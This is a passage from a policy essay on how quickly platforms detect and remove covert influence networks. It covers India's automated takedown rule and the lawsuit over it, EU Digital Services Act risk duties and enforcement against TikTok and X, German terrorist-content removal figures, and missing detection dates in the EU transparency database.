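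The most worrying evidence comes from India, where the February amendments also require large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove "exactly identical" copies of material that an authority has already had removed. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of exact copies, not to more requests from the authorities.

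A large number of removals doesn't prove that the removals were wrong. But in November the youth wing of the opposition Congress party sued Meta and the government, arguing that the system catches much more than exact copies. The blocked posts included a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute to the father of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. According to the petition, all they had in common was Gandhi's name or photograph. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) also reports that Instagram took down a legal news site's videos about Supreme Court proceedings and restricted a political cartoonist's account.

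Meta says it is neutral between parties, follows Indian law and is still refining the system. The Delhi High Court has adjourned the case until 18 January, so the party's account remains untested. Even so, the risk is clear when the officials who can trigger a removal deadline work for a government that the posts may criticise. Indian agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026.

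An exact-copy filter is also poorly suited to AI-assisted campaigns, because an operator can reword a post or alter a picture for less than a cent, and the new version no longer matches. Ordinary people who share a picture unchanged are much easier for the filter to catch.

### A duty to reduce the risk

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts and automated manipulation. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so.

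This duty avoids both weaknesses of deadlines because it applies without a notice and even if every post is lawful. But "reasonable" is hard to measure. The Act sets no maximum detection delay, so a platform could write a thorough risk assessment and still take eight months to find a network.

German data on terrorist content suggests that a general duty can remove much more than individual orders. Under the one-hour regulation, an authority can also require a platform that is repeatedly exposed to terrorist material to take its own protective measures. In 2025, German hosting companies removed 10,562 items through such measures, while German police issued 245 removal orders. Users complained about 42 of the removals, and the companies restored seven items, or 0.07% of everything they removed. The share removed by mistake may be higher, because the companies restored one in six of the items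 users complained about, and many people may not have bothered to complain.

Unlike India's rule, the EU regulation doesn't let authorities force platforms to use automated tools. Platforms that choose to use them must provide safeguards such as human oversight.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act has been slow compared with an election campaign. After Romania's presidential vote, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its handling of election risks, including coordinated manipulation. Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled the election 11 days earlier.

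A year later the Commission fined X €120 million, two years after it began investigating the company. It found that X's paid blue check marks misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that the company obstructed researchers' access to public data. The decision didn't concern how quickly X removes covert networks, but it could still shorten detection delays if X responds by giving outside investigators better data.

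### Rapid response during elections

The EU's code on disinformation offers a faster channel during elections. Fact-checkers and civil society groups that have signed the code can flag urgent posts or accounts to the platforms, which decide what to do under their own rules. The signatories can therefore flag false identities as well as illegal posts, and they may alert a platform before its own investigators notice anything.

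It's hard to tell how well this works. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes a task-force, chaired by the Commission, that is responsible for the rapid-response system. But on its own work there, Meta reports only that there have been no significant updates. On its commitment to provide data during elections and crises, it says only that it filled in the agreed template. Neither entry gives the number of flags or how long Meta took to respond. X, then called Twitter, left the code in 2023, so it isn't bound by these arrangements.

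### The missing date

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms publish their median response time to notices. They also list, in the EU's public database, the date of each post they act against and the date they acted.

The database has no field for the date when the platform found the post or received a notice. A platform that removes a post after 28 days may have missed it for 27 days and then acted within one, or received a complaint on the first day and ignored it for 27. The entry would look the same in both cases, although the platform would need better detection in the first and faster responses to complaints in the second. Subtracting the median in the transparency report wouldn't separate the two cases, because that median covers a different set of posts.

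Under the one-hour rule, each removal order carries a time stamp and the platform must report when it removed the material, so an authority can measure the response to the minute. But the order doesn't have to state when the material first appeared, so these records may not show how long it was online.

Truong and colleagues also want the database to include views, shares and follower counts, and to link decisions about the same account without revealing who owns it. Researchers studying covert networks would also need links between different accounts. Without those links, a platform that removes a network of 200 accounts adds 200 apparently unrelated decisions to the database, and nobody outside the company can work out when the campaign began.
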